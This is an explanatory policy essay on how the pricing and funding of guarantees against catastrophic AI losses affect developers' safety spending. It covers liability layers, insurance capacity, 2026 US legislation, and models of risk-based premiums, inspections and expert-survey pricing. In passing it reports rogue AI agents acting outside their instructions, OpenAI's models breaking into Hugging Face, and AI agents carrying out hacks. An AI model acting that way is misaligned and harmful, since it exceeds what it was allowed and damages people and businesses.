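# How pricing and funding of guarantees against catastrophic AI losses affect developers' safety spending

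## What a guarantee against catastrophic AI losses is

A guarantee against catastrophic AI losses is a promise made in advance, by a government or by the AI industry as a whole, to pay for AI-caused damage above a stated amount. American policy writers usually call it a backstop. The idea comes from guarantees for nuclear power and terrorism, two risks that private insurers would not cover alone. It is now discussed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. The United States has no such guarantee for AI.

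Suppose that a frontier model did $500 billion of damage, say by failing in the same way on the same day in thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities. That sum is hypothetical. None of the incidents that leading developers had recently disclosed did more than $1 billion of damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. A guarantee might ensure that every victim of such a disaster is paid, yet make the disaster more likely if developers spend less on precautions because someone else will bear the cost.

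### Who pays, layer by layer

The developer pays first, from its own assets, provided that a court holds it liable. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few legal precedents settle who is liable for a rogue agent, an AI system that acts outside its instructions, since both the developer and the business that deploys the model shape its behaviour. Developers also shift risk by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and many victims of a $500 billion accident would have no contract with the developer.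 Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, had none with OpenAI.

A developer that loses in court can pay only what it has. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* relays a Financial Times report of October 2025 that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance drawn from roughly $60 billion of investor funds. All of that money would cover 12% of the $500 billion. Market values are far larger. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies that might list at more than $1 trillion. But a share price reflects buyers' estimates of future profits, and it would almost certainly fall after such a disaster.

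Private insurance is the next layer. A policy pays up to its limit, and the developer's own assets must cover any losses above that. Limits for AI are low because many losses could occur at once. A home insurer can promise more than it holds in reserve as long as its customers' houses don't all burn on the same night, but a flaw in one widely used AI model could hit every business that runs it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Insurers also see little of how a customer uses AI, so they struggle to tell careful customers from careless ones.

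Other developers help to pay for losses above what the insurers cover, either by filling a pool beforehand or through a post-event levy, which firms owe after a loss. In July 2026, 37 authors outlined a layer of this kind for AI. They came from the AI insurer AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali, with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the research institute RAND. According to CSIS's summary, private parties would retain roughly the first $500 million of a loss, and an industry pool in the low tens of billions would pay next.

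The government pays whatever the private share and the pool don't cover. If the pool held $30 billion, the two would pay $30.5 billion of the $500 billion loss, and the government would owe the other $469.5 billion, about 94%. Without a guarantee, victims bear the part of the loss that nobody can pay, unless the government decides after the disaster to help them.

*What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a short Bloomberg Law article by insurance lawyers, observes that insurance may become largely irrelevant if AI does harm on a civilisational scale. The same applies to a guarantee, which is meant for losses large enough to bankrupt a company but small enough that courts and a treasury still function.

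### Five terms

The argument over guarantees needs a few words from insurance and law.

- The *premium* is what the developer pays for the promise, whether or not a disaster follows. Example: $200 million a year into a federal fund.
- The *retention* is the part of a loss that the developer must bear before the guarantee pays. Example: the first $500 million.
- The *covered loss* is the part above the retention, which the guarantee pays. Example: with that retention, $499.5 billion of a $500 billion loss.
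- *Moral hazard* is the weakening of the motive to prevent a loss when someone else will pay for it. Example: a developer skips a last month of testing because damage above $500 million will cost it nothing.
- A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order, and liability therefore deters it too little. Example: a developer with $60 billion loses the same $60 billion whether its model does $60 billion of damage or $500 billion.

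The moral hazard a guarantee creates depends on whether it covers losses the developer could have paid itself. The developer with $60 billion is judgment-proof beyond that amount, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $440 billion of a $500 billion loss. A guarantee that starts at $60 billion therefore doesn't weaken its financial motive to prevent losses. If the guarantee starts at $500 million and the developer owes nothing more, it protects $59.5 billion of the developer's own money, and moral hazard is a serious concern. A premium might restore the motive, but only if it responds to what the developer does, and how steeply it responds matters more than how large it is.

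The same comparison shows that a retention of half a billion dollars is lax for a leading developer, because it is under 1% of the developer's funds. It can look strict because a loss of that size would ruin most companies.

### Pricing and funding are separate decisions

Pricing a guarantee means deciding what each developer pays for it. A risk-based premium falls when the developer makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. A flat premium, which can be any amount including zero, stays the same whatever the developer does about safety.

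The designer also has to decide how to fund the guarantee, which means choosing whose money covers the payout, mainly taxpayers' or the industry's. Pricing and funding are separate decisions. For example, a treasury could charge each developer according to its measured risk and still cover the losses from a catastrophe itself, while an industry pool could charge every member the same amount regardless of how careful it is.

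American schemes outside AI come close to all four combinations. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal share of terrorism losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of large nuclear reactors owe equal assessments per reactor if damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Riskier banks pay higher rates into the federal deposit insurance fund. Federal flood insurance has priced each property by its own risk since 2021, and the Treasury lends to the programme when claims exceed premiums.

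| | Public money covers the payout | Industry money covers the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (no charge in advance) | Price-Anderson Act, industry layer (equal assessments per reactor) |
| Risk-based premium | Federal flood insurance (rates by property, loans from the Treasury) | Federal deposit insurance (higher rates for riskier banks) |

The table simplifies these schemes. For instance, the Treasury can recover some terrorism payments later through surcharges on policyholders, and a federal credit line backs the banks' fund. Britain's Pool Re, which covers terrorism, is a mutual (an insurer owned by its members) backed by the government, so it fits in two columns.

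Debate about AI often confuses how a guarantee is priced with how it is funded. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a guarantee modeled on the nuclear scheme rather than the terrorism scheme, because the 37-author July sketch warned that the terrorism scheme works as a subsidy and cited evidence of moral hazard in it. CSIS responds with a funding rule, under which federal money would cover only losses beyond what industry money covers, so that insurers and developers keep a financial stake in preventing losses. But the terrorism scheme both charges no premium in advance and relies on public money, so evidence of moral hazard in it cannot by itself show which of the two is responsible.

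Funding a guarantee with industry money doesn't automatically reward care either. Suppose five developers equally share a $30 billion levy after an accident at one of them. By preventing the accident, that developer would have saved itself $6 billion and its four rivals a combined $24 billion. Its financial incentive to prevent losses in this layer is therefore a fifth of what it would be if it paid the whole levy.

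In the newest proposal for industry funding, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual for frontier AI companies that would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. Because standards and peer review would be conditions of membership, the mutual could raise safety spending even if every member paid the same contribution, provided that the other members were willing to enforce those conditions against a rival.

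### The insurance market in late 2026

The case for a guarantee starts from a gap in private cover, and published figures leave little doubt that it exists. The Financial Times report of October 2025 put OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, which is 0.06% of $500 billion. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy against errors by AI models with a limit of up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CSIS gives limits of up to $50 million for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, both specialist insurers. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells it.

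Anthropic made a similar statement to investors in the registration statement for its share offering. It wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to match the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in the National Law Review. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without an upper limit) and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the statement about capacity is weak evidence on its own. Lewin-Smith has a commercial interest because he sells the scarce coverage. The policy limits are stronger evidence, and they also suggest that insurers' capacity is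 limited.

Insurers are also moving to exclude AI risk from ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, although few are in use so far. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they also matter for a guarantee. If one model failed, thousands of these businesses would suffer losses, and the less their own insurers paid, the more of the loss would be left for the developer or the state.

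Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that worries about the insurability of AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". According to CSIS, they reason that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market should grow as the one for cyber insurance did. Their argument may well hold for chatbot errors and faulty hiring tools, but it is less convincing for a $500 billion loss, because the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and its customers' losses were less likely to occur at the same time.

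Small insurance policies can still affect safety. The Journal reports that insurers often test a model by simulation before they cover it, which is a kind of outside audit. A small layer of private insurance beneath a guarantee may therefore be worthwhile for what the insurer learns, even when it adds almost nothing to what victims receive.

### Guarantees and liability exemptions in the politics of 2026

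Calls for a federal guarantee have come mainly from the insurance side and from policy researchers. The Journal mentions unnamed industry officials who want the government to provide one. The July sketch has 37 authors, who broadly favour government involvement, by CSIS's account, and several of their employers sell or broker insurance. CSIS itself recommends that Congress prepare the law now and bring it into force in stages, once data on incidents exist. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored CSIS's research, which also recommends Fathom's scheme for licensed AI verifiers. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher, has made a related but different proposal, that governments require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He hopes that compulsory cover and the insurers' scrutiny would force developers to invest in safety.

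A guarantee can change developers' behaviour from the day a legislature enacts it. If they take less care because of it, the public carries more risk even in years when the Treasury pays nothing. CSIS leaves out this risk when it replies to optimists about private insurance that, if they are right, the guarantee would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the Trump administration's view in September 2026, when he told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI developers a liability exemption, or "a blank check on liability". He argued that the best safeguard is that developers will have to answer for what they build. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, he said that the companies were asking for an exemption. The requests that FedScoop describes are narrower.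 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations between companies, and OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI.

A liability exemption removes the developer's legal duty to pay, and if no one else is bound to pay, the victims bear the loss. Under a guarantee, the victims receive money, the duty to pay can remain in law, and the guarantor can ask in return for a premium, a large retention, inspections, or repayment from a developer that was reckless. But if the guarantee is free and the guarantor never claims anything back, the developer has the same incentives as under an exemption for damage above the retention, because it stands to lose exactly as much. Bessent's objection therefore applies fully to a free guarantee, but not to one that costs a careless developer more than a careful one.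 In the exchange that FedScoop reports, he was not asked about either kind of guarantee.

Some state bills offer developers partial exemptions from liability in return for safety checks. Ohio's House Bill 628, still in committee in August 2026, would give developers a presumption against liability for harms in a risk category that a licensed verifier had checked. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation to the verifier or concealment of later risks. The bill would reward developers for passing the check, but it would not set aside money for people harmed by a model that had passed.

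In Congress, most of the movement was toward more liability. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators, according to a law firm's survey from mid-November (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). That same month, the White House moved toward less liability, but only for action by regulators, not for compensation to victims. Its AI task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least twelve months so that companies would report serious incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage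 AI Disclosure*).

Neither Crowell & Moring's account of the liability bills nor Baker Botts' summary of Anthropic's draft federal bill mentions a guarantee, and no official proposal for one had appeared in the news by early December 2026. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, intend to legislate on AI safety, but they will need the signature of a president who has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

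## Why the slope of the premium matters more than its level

A developer deciding whether to spend another dollar on safety compares that dollar with what it would save. The premium for a guarantee affects this decision only if the extra spending would change the premium, so a flat charge of $900 million a year gives the developer no more reason to be careful than no charge at all.

The result has exceptions because the premium's level can affect how many developers there are, how many models they build, whether they join a voluntary scheme and how close they come to bankruptcy.

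### When a developer stops spending on safety

Suppose a developer spends s dollars a year on safety. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is p(s), which falls as s rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. A catastrophe does harm H. The developer bears the retention R, the guarantee pays the remaining H − R, and the developer pays a premium π(s). Its expected cost for the year is

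s + p(s)R + π(s).

The developer keeps spending as long as an extra dollar lowers the other two terms by more than a dollar. It stops where

−p′(s)R − π′(s) = 1.

Here p′(s) is the change in the probability when the developer spends one more dollar, and π′(s) is the change in the premium. Neither is ever positive, so the minus signs turn them into savings. The first saving is the fall in the developer's own expected loss, and the second is the premium slope.

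For society as a whole it makes no difference who pays for the harm. The total cost is s + p(s)H, and spending should continue until

−p′(s)H = 1.

The two conditions agree when −π′(s) = −p′(s)(H − R), meaning that each extra dollar of safety spending cuts the premium by as much as it cuts the expected covered loss.

Adding a constant to the premium doesn't change how much the developer spends on safety. The constant could be a surcharge for administration, or a subsidy so large that taxpayers bear the whole expected cost of the guarantee. The developer pays or receives it at every level of safety, so it doesn't affect what the developer saves by being safer. In this sense, the source of the money doesn't matter. Public or industry money weakens care only if it comes with a lower retention or a flatter premium.

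The core of this model comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) compares insurers that have information about their customers' behaviour with insurers that don't. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) considers what happens when the law forces an injurer to insure the full loss. If the insurer can observe the injurer's care and base the premium on it, the injurer takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't, the injurer takes none, because it pays none of the loss itself and taking care doesn't lower its premium.

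His example is a nuclear utility with a net worth of $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy. The utility might skip extra inspections or better worker training if these wouldn't change its premium. Without the policy, it would at least have had its own $200 million to protect.

*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models a similar problem for a company that sells medical AI. The insurer sees the losses but not the company's effort, so it charges a fixed premium and pays a set share of each loss. If the company cares only about its average costs, the premium does not affect its effort. If the insurer pays nine-tenths of every loss, the company weighs its effort against the remaining tenth.

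### An example with numbers

The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. Suppose a developer that spends s on safety has a yearly probability of catastrophe of p(s) = 1% × e^(−s/$100m). The risk is 1% a year with no safety spending, and each $100 million spent divides it by about 2.7. A catastrophe would cause $500 billion of harm, and the developer has $50 billion of assets.

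Suppose the premium reflects a share k of any true change in the expected covered loss. A flat premium has k = 0 and a full risk-based premium has k = 1. The developer then behaves as if a catastrophe would cost it R + k(H − R). Call this sum its stake. With this risk curve, it spends

s = $100m × ln(stake ÷ $10bn),

or nothing if its stake is below $10 billion.

The stake is the retention plus whatever part of the covered loss the premium passes back to the developer.

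| Premium and retention | Stake | Safety spending | Yearly risk | Safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, $20bn retention | $20bn | $69m | 0.5% | $2,569m |
| Flat, $50bn retention | $50bn | $161m | 0.2% | $1,161m |
| Reflects 20% of changes in risk, $50bn retention | $140bn | $264m | 0.07% | $621m |
| Full risk-based, $50bn retention | $500bn | $391m | 0.02% | $491m |

Under the flat premium (second row), the expected covered loss is 0.2% of $450 billion, so a guarantor would have to charge $900 million a year to break even. Under the full risk-based premium (last row), it would have to charge $90 million. The developer with the flat premium pays ten times as much for its guarantee and spends less than half as much on safety. At its safety spending of $161 million, one more dollar would reduce the developer's own expected losses by a dollar and the guarantor's by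 nine, but the flat premium passes none of the guarantor's savings back to the developer.

Suppose the Treasury takes $90 million off every risk-based bill. A developer that spends $391 million on safety then pays nothing for its guarantee, and taxpayers bear the entire expected cost. The developer still spends $391 million, because cutting back to $161 million would raise its bill from zero to $810 million.

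A percentage subsidy would lower the slope of the premium as well as its level. If the Treasury paid half of each bill, the slope would halve, the developer's stake would fall to $275 billion, its safety spending would fall to $331 million, and the yearly risk would rise to 0.036%. A government that wants to make the guarantee cheaper without reducing safety spending should therefore take a fixed sum off the bill.

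In the third row, a premium that reflects only a fifth of the true changes in risk still achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction in total cost, because the first extra dollars of safety spending are the most productive in this example. This is encouraging, since a guarantor may not be able to measure AI risk well. If safety research reduced risk only after a very large outlay, a weak slope might achieve nothing.

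Cristian Trout, who co-wrote the proposal for a mutual and works for the insurer AIUC, makes the same distinction in a footnote to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He tentatively suggests that if an insurer overestimates some firms' risk and underestimates others', moral hazard need not follow as long as the slope stays accurate. The algebra supports this claim as it applies to care. He adds that wrong levels would cause adverse selection, in which overcharged firms leave and undercharged ones stay, unless the law made every firm take part.

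### Where the guarantee starts

Without any guarantee, the developer in the example would spend $161 million on safety. A flat-priced guarantee that covers only losses above $50 billion, the value of the developer's assets, leaves that figure unchanged. It adds no moral hazard, but the risk stays at ten times the level that would be best for society. The guarantee benefits the victims, who receive $450 billion that they would otherwise have lost.

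If the guarantee starts at $20 billion instead, safety spending falls from $161 million to $69 million and a catastrophe becomes two and a half times as likely. If the developer had to pay only the first $500 million of losses, the size of the first private layer in the July 2026 sketch, it would spend nothing on safety, because its first dollar of safety spending would save it only five cents. Charges for the industry pool above that layer might restore some of the incentive.

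A premium that rises with risk can make up for a low retention. With a $20 billion retention, a premium that reflects just over 6% of true changes in risk brings safety spending back to $161 million. With a $500 million retention, about 10% is enough. Under a full risk-based premium, the retention does not affect safety spending, because the developer's stake is $500 billion at any retention.

A high retention still protects against a badly measured premium, because the guarantor can set it without estimating the developer's risk. But it only works up to the amount the developer can pay.

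These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer owes damages for any catastrophe it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it owes nothing if it met the court's standard of care. Shavell (1986) shows that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because meeting the standard frees them from liability altogether. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) also finds that the two rules produce different incentives when the injurer can't pay in full.

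In the example, a developer with $50 billion would still not meet a standard of $391 million, because falling short costs it only $261 million a year ($161 million in safety spending and $100 million in expected losses). A developer with more than about $184 billion would meet the standard. If a flat-priced guarantee then capped that developer's losses at $50 billion, it would cut its safety spending from $391 million to $161 million. So a guarantee can do more damage under negligence than under strict liability, at least where courts know the right standard.

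### Whether to build the model at all

So far the developer has chosen only how carefully to work. Economists call this care and distinguish it from activity, which is how much of the risky thing someone does. In Trout's driving example, activity is the number of miles driven and care is how cautiously one drives each mile. For AI, activity includes how many large models companies train and how many companies train them.

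The level of the premium affects whether a developer builds a model at all, because that decision depends on total costs. Suppose a year's work on a model is worth $600 million to both the developer and society, before subtracting safety spending, premiums or harm. With a free guarantee and a $50 billion retention, the developer expects to pay $261 million and goes ahead. The total cost to society is $1,161 million, so the project does more harm than good.

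A flat premium of $900 million would stop the project, which is better than letting it proceed with too little care. A full risk-based premium is better still, because the developer would take more care, face a total cost of $491 million and go ahead with a worthwhile project.

A subsidy can do harm even if it doesn't change the slope. If the Treasury takes $90 million off the risk-based bill, the developer's total cost falls to $401 million. The developer will then build a model worth $450 million, although the full cost to society is $491 million. Subsidies may also draw in more developers. If each runs an independent 0.02% yearly risk, going from five developers to ten raises the combined yearly risk from about 0.1% to about 0.2%, even though all are equally careful.

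Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives a case in which only the level of the premium matters. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever anyone does about safety. Some people gain 5 from it and others gain 15. If anyone who takes part must pay the expected harm of 10, the first group stays out and the second goes ahead, which is the best outcome. The slope is zero, but that doesn't matter because nobody can make the activity safer.

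A fee can also vary with the amount of activity but not with the care taken. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that the United States once set its nuclear indemnity fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount. Such a fee could influence the size of the plant an operator built, but not how safely the operator ran it. For AI, he proposes a compulsory government guarantee with a risk-based fee for each training run. He compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which makes someone pay for the harm their activity does to others. He would spend the revenue on safety research, but the fee would affect care in the same way if the government kept the money.

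### Whether developers would join voluntarily

A developer that can't pay for a whole catastrophe has little reason to buy full cover. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. Seven-tenths of this person's premium for full cover would go toward damage they wouldn't have to pay for without insurance.

The developer in the example is in the same position. Without a guarantee, it expects to pay $261 million a year for safety and its own losses. With a full risk-based guarantee, it would pay $491 million, so it would refuse to join. To persuade it to join, the guarantor would have to offer a discount of $230 million a year, which means waiving the whole $90 million premium and paying the developer another $140 million.

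By contrast, the developer would pay up to $92 million a year to join a flat-priced guarantee with a $20 billion retention. That is a small fraction of the $2.4 billion in expected claims, and the guarantee would more than double the risk of a catastrophe. If participation is voluntary, developers will tend to prefer guarantees that make them less careful. A government that wants a steep premium probably has to make the guarantee compulsory or tie it to something else developers want.

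### When the developer might go bankrupt

The fixed part of the premium does not affect the developer's safety spending unless paying it reduces what the developer has to lose. Shavell calls this exception premium-related moral hazard. Someone with $200,000 who faces a $1 million liability has $200,000 to lose. If that person pays a $30,000 premium for partial cover that would not prevent bankruptcy, they have only $170,000 left to lose and so less reason to take care.

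A flat premium of $900 million would have little effect at first on the developer in the example, reducing its assets to $49.1 billion and its safety spending by about $2 million. After ten such payments, with no new earnings to replace them, its assets would fall to $41 billion and its safety spending to $141 million.

Limited assets can also have the opposite effect and lead a firm to spend more on safety, a complication the economist T. Randolph Beard raised in 1990. When a firm goes bankrupt, its creditors and victims take whatever money is left, but they can't take what it has already spent on safety. Limited assets therefore act as a subsidy for care, and in principle a firm with few assets could even take too much care.

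The subsidy roughly equals the probability of the accident. If a firm has a 30% chance of losing everything to its victims, a dollar spent on care costs its owners about 70 cents, because on average they would have lost the other 30 cents anyway. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the dollar costs them 99.8 cents. In the example, this discount would raise safety spending by about $200,000 on a base of $161 million. Shavell notes that the effect weakens as accidents become rarer, and Trout concludes that it would do little to offset the judgment-proof problem for catastrophic risks.

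Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) in which owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. When a large damages bill is the main threat to the firm's survival, the firm may take more care than one that could pay in full. When weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than the ordinary judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

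This changes the earlier conclusion about where a guarantee should start. If the owners would lose $50 billion of future profits on top of the $50 billion of assets, their stake without a guarantee is $100 billion, and the developer spends $230 million on safety. A flat-priced guarantee that starts at $50 billion and keeps the company in business protects those profits, so safety spending falls to $161 million. To avoid moral hazard, the guarantee has to leave the owners with as much to lose as before, for instance by making them hand over the company's shares if the guarantee pays out.

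Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance helps firms in financial trouble, partly because they think it delays the cost of liability. They would rather require firms to hold minimum assets. Trout objects that this requirement could push more firms towards closure. He adds that insurance brings some of the cost forward, since firms pay premiums before any accident. He doesn't settle whether regular premiums would make a struggling firm more careful or just add to its financial trouble.

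How much a cash shortage reduces safety spending depends on the slope of the premium. Suppose cash is so scarce that each dollar the developer pays out this year costs its owners $1.50. Under a flat premium with a $50 billion retention, safety spending falls from $161 million to $120 million. Under a full risk-based premium, it falls only from $391 million to $388 million, because safety spending also saves cash by lowering the premium. This requires the premium to fall promptly when the developer becomes safer. A high flat premium doesn't offer that saving, and by draining cash it could lead a financially weak developer to cut its safety budget further.

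### Customers and lenders

The market, as well as liability, can give a firm a reason to reduce risk. If customers know an accident would harm them and can judge how likely it is, they will pay less for a riskier product. Shavell therefore argues that rules requiring firms to hold assets or insurance tend to be undesirable when the victims are the firm's own customers.

A guarantee could weaken that reason. Suppose hospitals, banks and other customers would bear $100 billion of the unpaid losses from a catastrophe, and they understood the risk. Their reluctance to buy would raise the developer's stake from $50 billion to $150 billion and its safety spending to $271 million. If a flat-priced guarantee then promised to compensate them, they could stop worrying about the risk, and spending would fall back to $161 million. How much this matters in practice depends on how well customers can judge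 the safety of a frontier model. Most customers probably can't judge it well, since even insurers struggle. Victims who have no dealings with the developer can't exert this pressure.

Lenders have a similar interest. Suppose the developer also owes $10 billion to lenders who rank equally with its victims in bankruptcy. After a $500 billion catastrophe without a guarantee, the developer would have $50 billion of assets to meet claims of $510 billion, and the lenders would lose about $9 billion. With a guarantee that left the developer owing its victims only $50 billion, the lenders would lose less than $2 billion. They would have less reason to ask about safety before lending, or to charge a risky developer more. The guarantor could restore that incentive by claiming repayment from the developer, at the same rank as the lenders, for everything it paid to victims.

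## How a premium could be made to follow AI risk

A guarantor cannot observe the probability that a developer will cause a catastrophe, so it has to base the premium on something it can observe, such as the size of a model, an inspector's findings, expert opinion or the price of a bond. The developer then has a reason to improve whatever the premium is based on, which may or may not make a catastrophe less likely.

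### Charging by size

The simplest premium is calculated with a formula based on the computing power used to train a model, the number of its parameters (the values that training adjusts) or the developer's revenue. An agency writes the formula, and an auditor can check the figures the developer reports. The developer pays less if it trains fewer or smaller models, or sells less.

These formulas base the fee mostly on activity. Two developers with equally large models pay the same fee, even if one tests its model for three months and the other for three days.

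A fee on computing power might even discourage care. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests takes computing power, so if the fee covers that training, a more careful developer pays more.

Developers can also reduce the measured quantity without reducing the danger. Better algorithms let them train an equally capable model with less computing power. Trout would therefore charge for "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by an agency's estimate of algorithmic efficiency. But a developer knows its own algorithms better than the agency does, and it pays less if the estimate is too low. Parameter counts are even easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a smaller model for longer. A premium based on revenue would leave out any model that a developer uses only in-house, even a dangerous one.

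### Charging by inspection

An insurer or agency could instead send inspectors and add a surcharge for the weaknesses they find. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurers that covers liability for US reactors, already does this. Its inspectors give each site an Engineering Rating Factor, which can raise the site's premium above the base rate. According to Trout, the factor correlates with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. So different inspectors can agree about which plants are well run. It is harder to establish whether the better-rated plants are also less likely to melt down, because serious accidents are so rare.

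AI is in one respect easier to inspect than a reactor, because testers can cheaply and repeatedly attack a working model to find its weaknesses (known in the industry as red-teaming). Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, also notes that cyber insurers used to rely on long yearly questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. A premium based on such scans could fall soon after a developer improved its safeguards and rise again if the developer dropped them.

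The developer pays less if it passes more checks, but it can sometimes pass them without becoming safer. It might train the model on questions like those in the test, or submit a cautious version for testing and release a less cautious one. According to *Insurance Pricing Distortions and Moral Hazard*, banks facing steeper risk-based charges became safer more often, but they also exploited gaps in the rules.

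Developers may also move money from precautions that inspectors can't see to ones they can. Suppose an audit gives credit for testing whether a model will help make a weapon, but not for limiting what the model can do on the developer's own network. The developer will spend on the tests even if the limits would prevent more harm.

A private insurer bases its premiums on its own costs, which depend on what courts award as well as on what goes wrong. Trout reports that cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the expected payout but makes another breach more likely, because the policyholder doesn't learn what went wrong.

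### Charging by expert opinion

Under Trout's AI Disaster Insurance Program, a compulsory government guarantee, developers that train models above a threshold of effective compute would pay a fee for each training run. The program would rely on a survey instead of inspectors. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and a panel of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate how likely each disaster was.

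The survey might run once a year, with the fee scale fixed until the next one. A developer that had not answered the latest survey would not be allowed to train a new frontier model. Trout expects the survey to cost less than inspections. He also thinks it would protect secrets better, since a developer could reveal what its private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself.

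Forecasters normally earn rewards for being right. That doesn't work for a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, because the panel would almost never learn who was right. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It compares people's answers only with other people's answers. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the panel will choose each of the possible answers. The respondent's score is

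Σ x log(x̄/ȳ) + α Σ x̄ log(y/x̄).

Both sums run over the possible answers, and log is the natural logarithm. For each answer:

- x is 1 if the respondent chose it and 0 if not.
- x̄ is the share of the panel that chose it.
- y is the respondent's prediction of that share.
- ȳ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions of that share (an average that multiplies the numbers instead of adding them).

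The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The first sum rewards an answer that is more common than the panel predicted. The second is zero if the respondent predicted every share exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose respondents are asked how likely a model of a certain size is to cause a disaster within a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they all make the same predictions.

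| Answer | Share that chose it | Predicted share | First part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% | 20% | 35% | log 0.57 = −0.56 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 40% | 40% | log 1 = 0 |
| Over 0.1% | 40% | 25% | log 1.6 = 0.47 |

Respondents who chose the highest estimate receive log 1.6 for the first part of the score, because 40% of the panel chose it and the panel had predicted only 25%. With α set to 1, the second part subtracts 0.08 from everyone's score for imperfect predictions. The total is 0.39 for respondents who chose the highest estimate and −0.64 for those who chose the lowest.

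This rule rewards honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. Someone who believes the risk is over 0.1% expects that answer to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, and so expects it to score well. Honesty is what game theorists call a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning that a respondent who expects the others to be honest, and has nothing else at stake, does best by being honest too. But the formula doesn't depend on whether a disaster happens, so panel members still collect their rewards if their honest answers are wrong.

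Developers have another stake in their answers, because they pay the fee. Suppose 200 respondents put the yearly risk at 0.02%, the covered loss would be $450 billion, and the fee is the average estimate times that loss, or $90 million. A developer that answers zero instead lowers its fee by $450,000. Trout suggests paying so much for honest answers that such savings don't matter. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's answer when it calculates that developer's fee.

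If the agency ignores a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee, the developer gains nothing by guessing low, but it can still gain by guessing high because that raises its rivals' fees. Answering 2% instead of 0.02% would add about $45 million to each rival's fee. Trout presents this incentive as an obstacle to collusion, since any developer could profit by breaking an agreement to keep estimates low. But one firm could also push its rivals' fees up by half. The agency could avoid most of that increase by using the median estimate, which barely changes in response to a single extreme answer.

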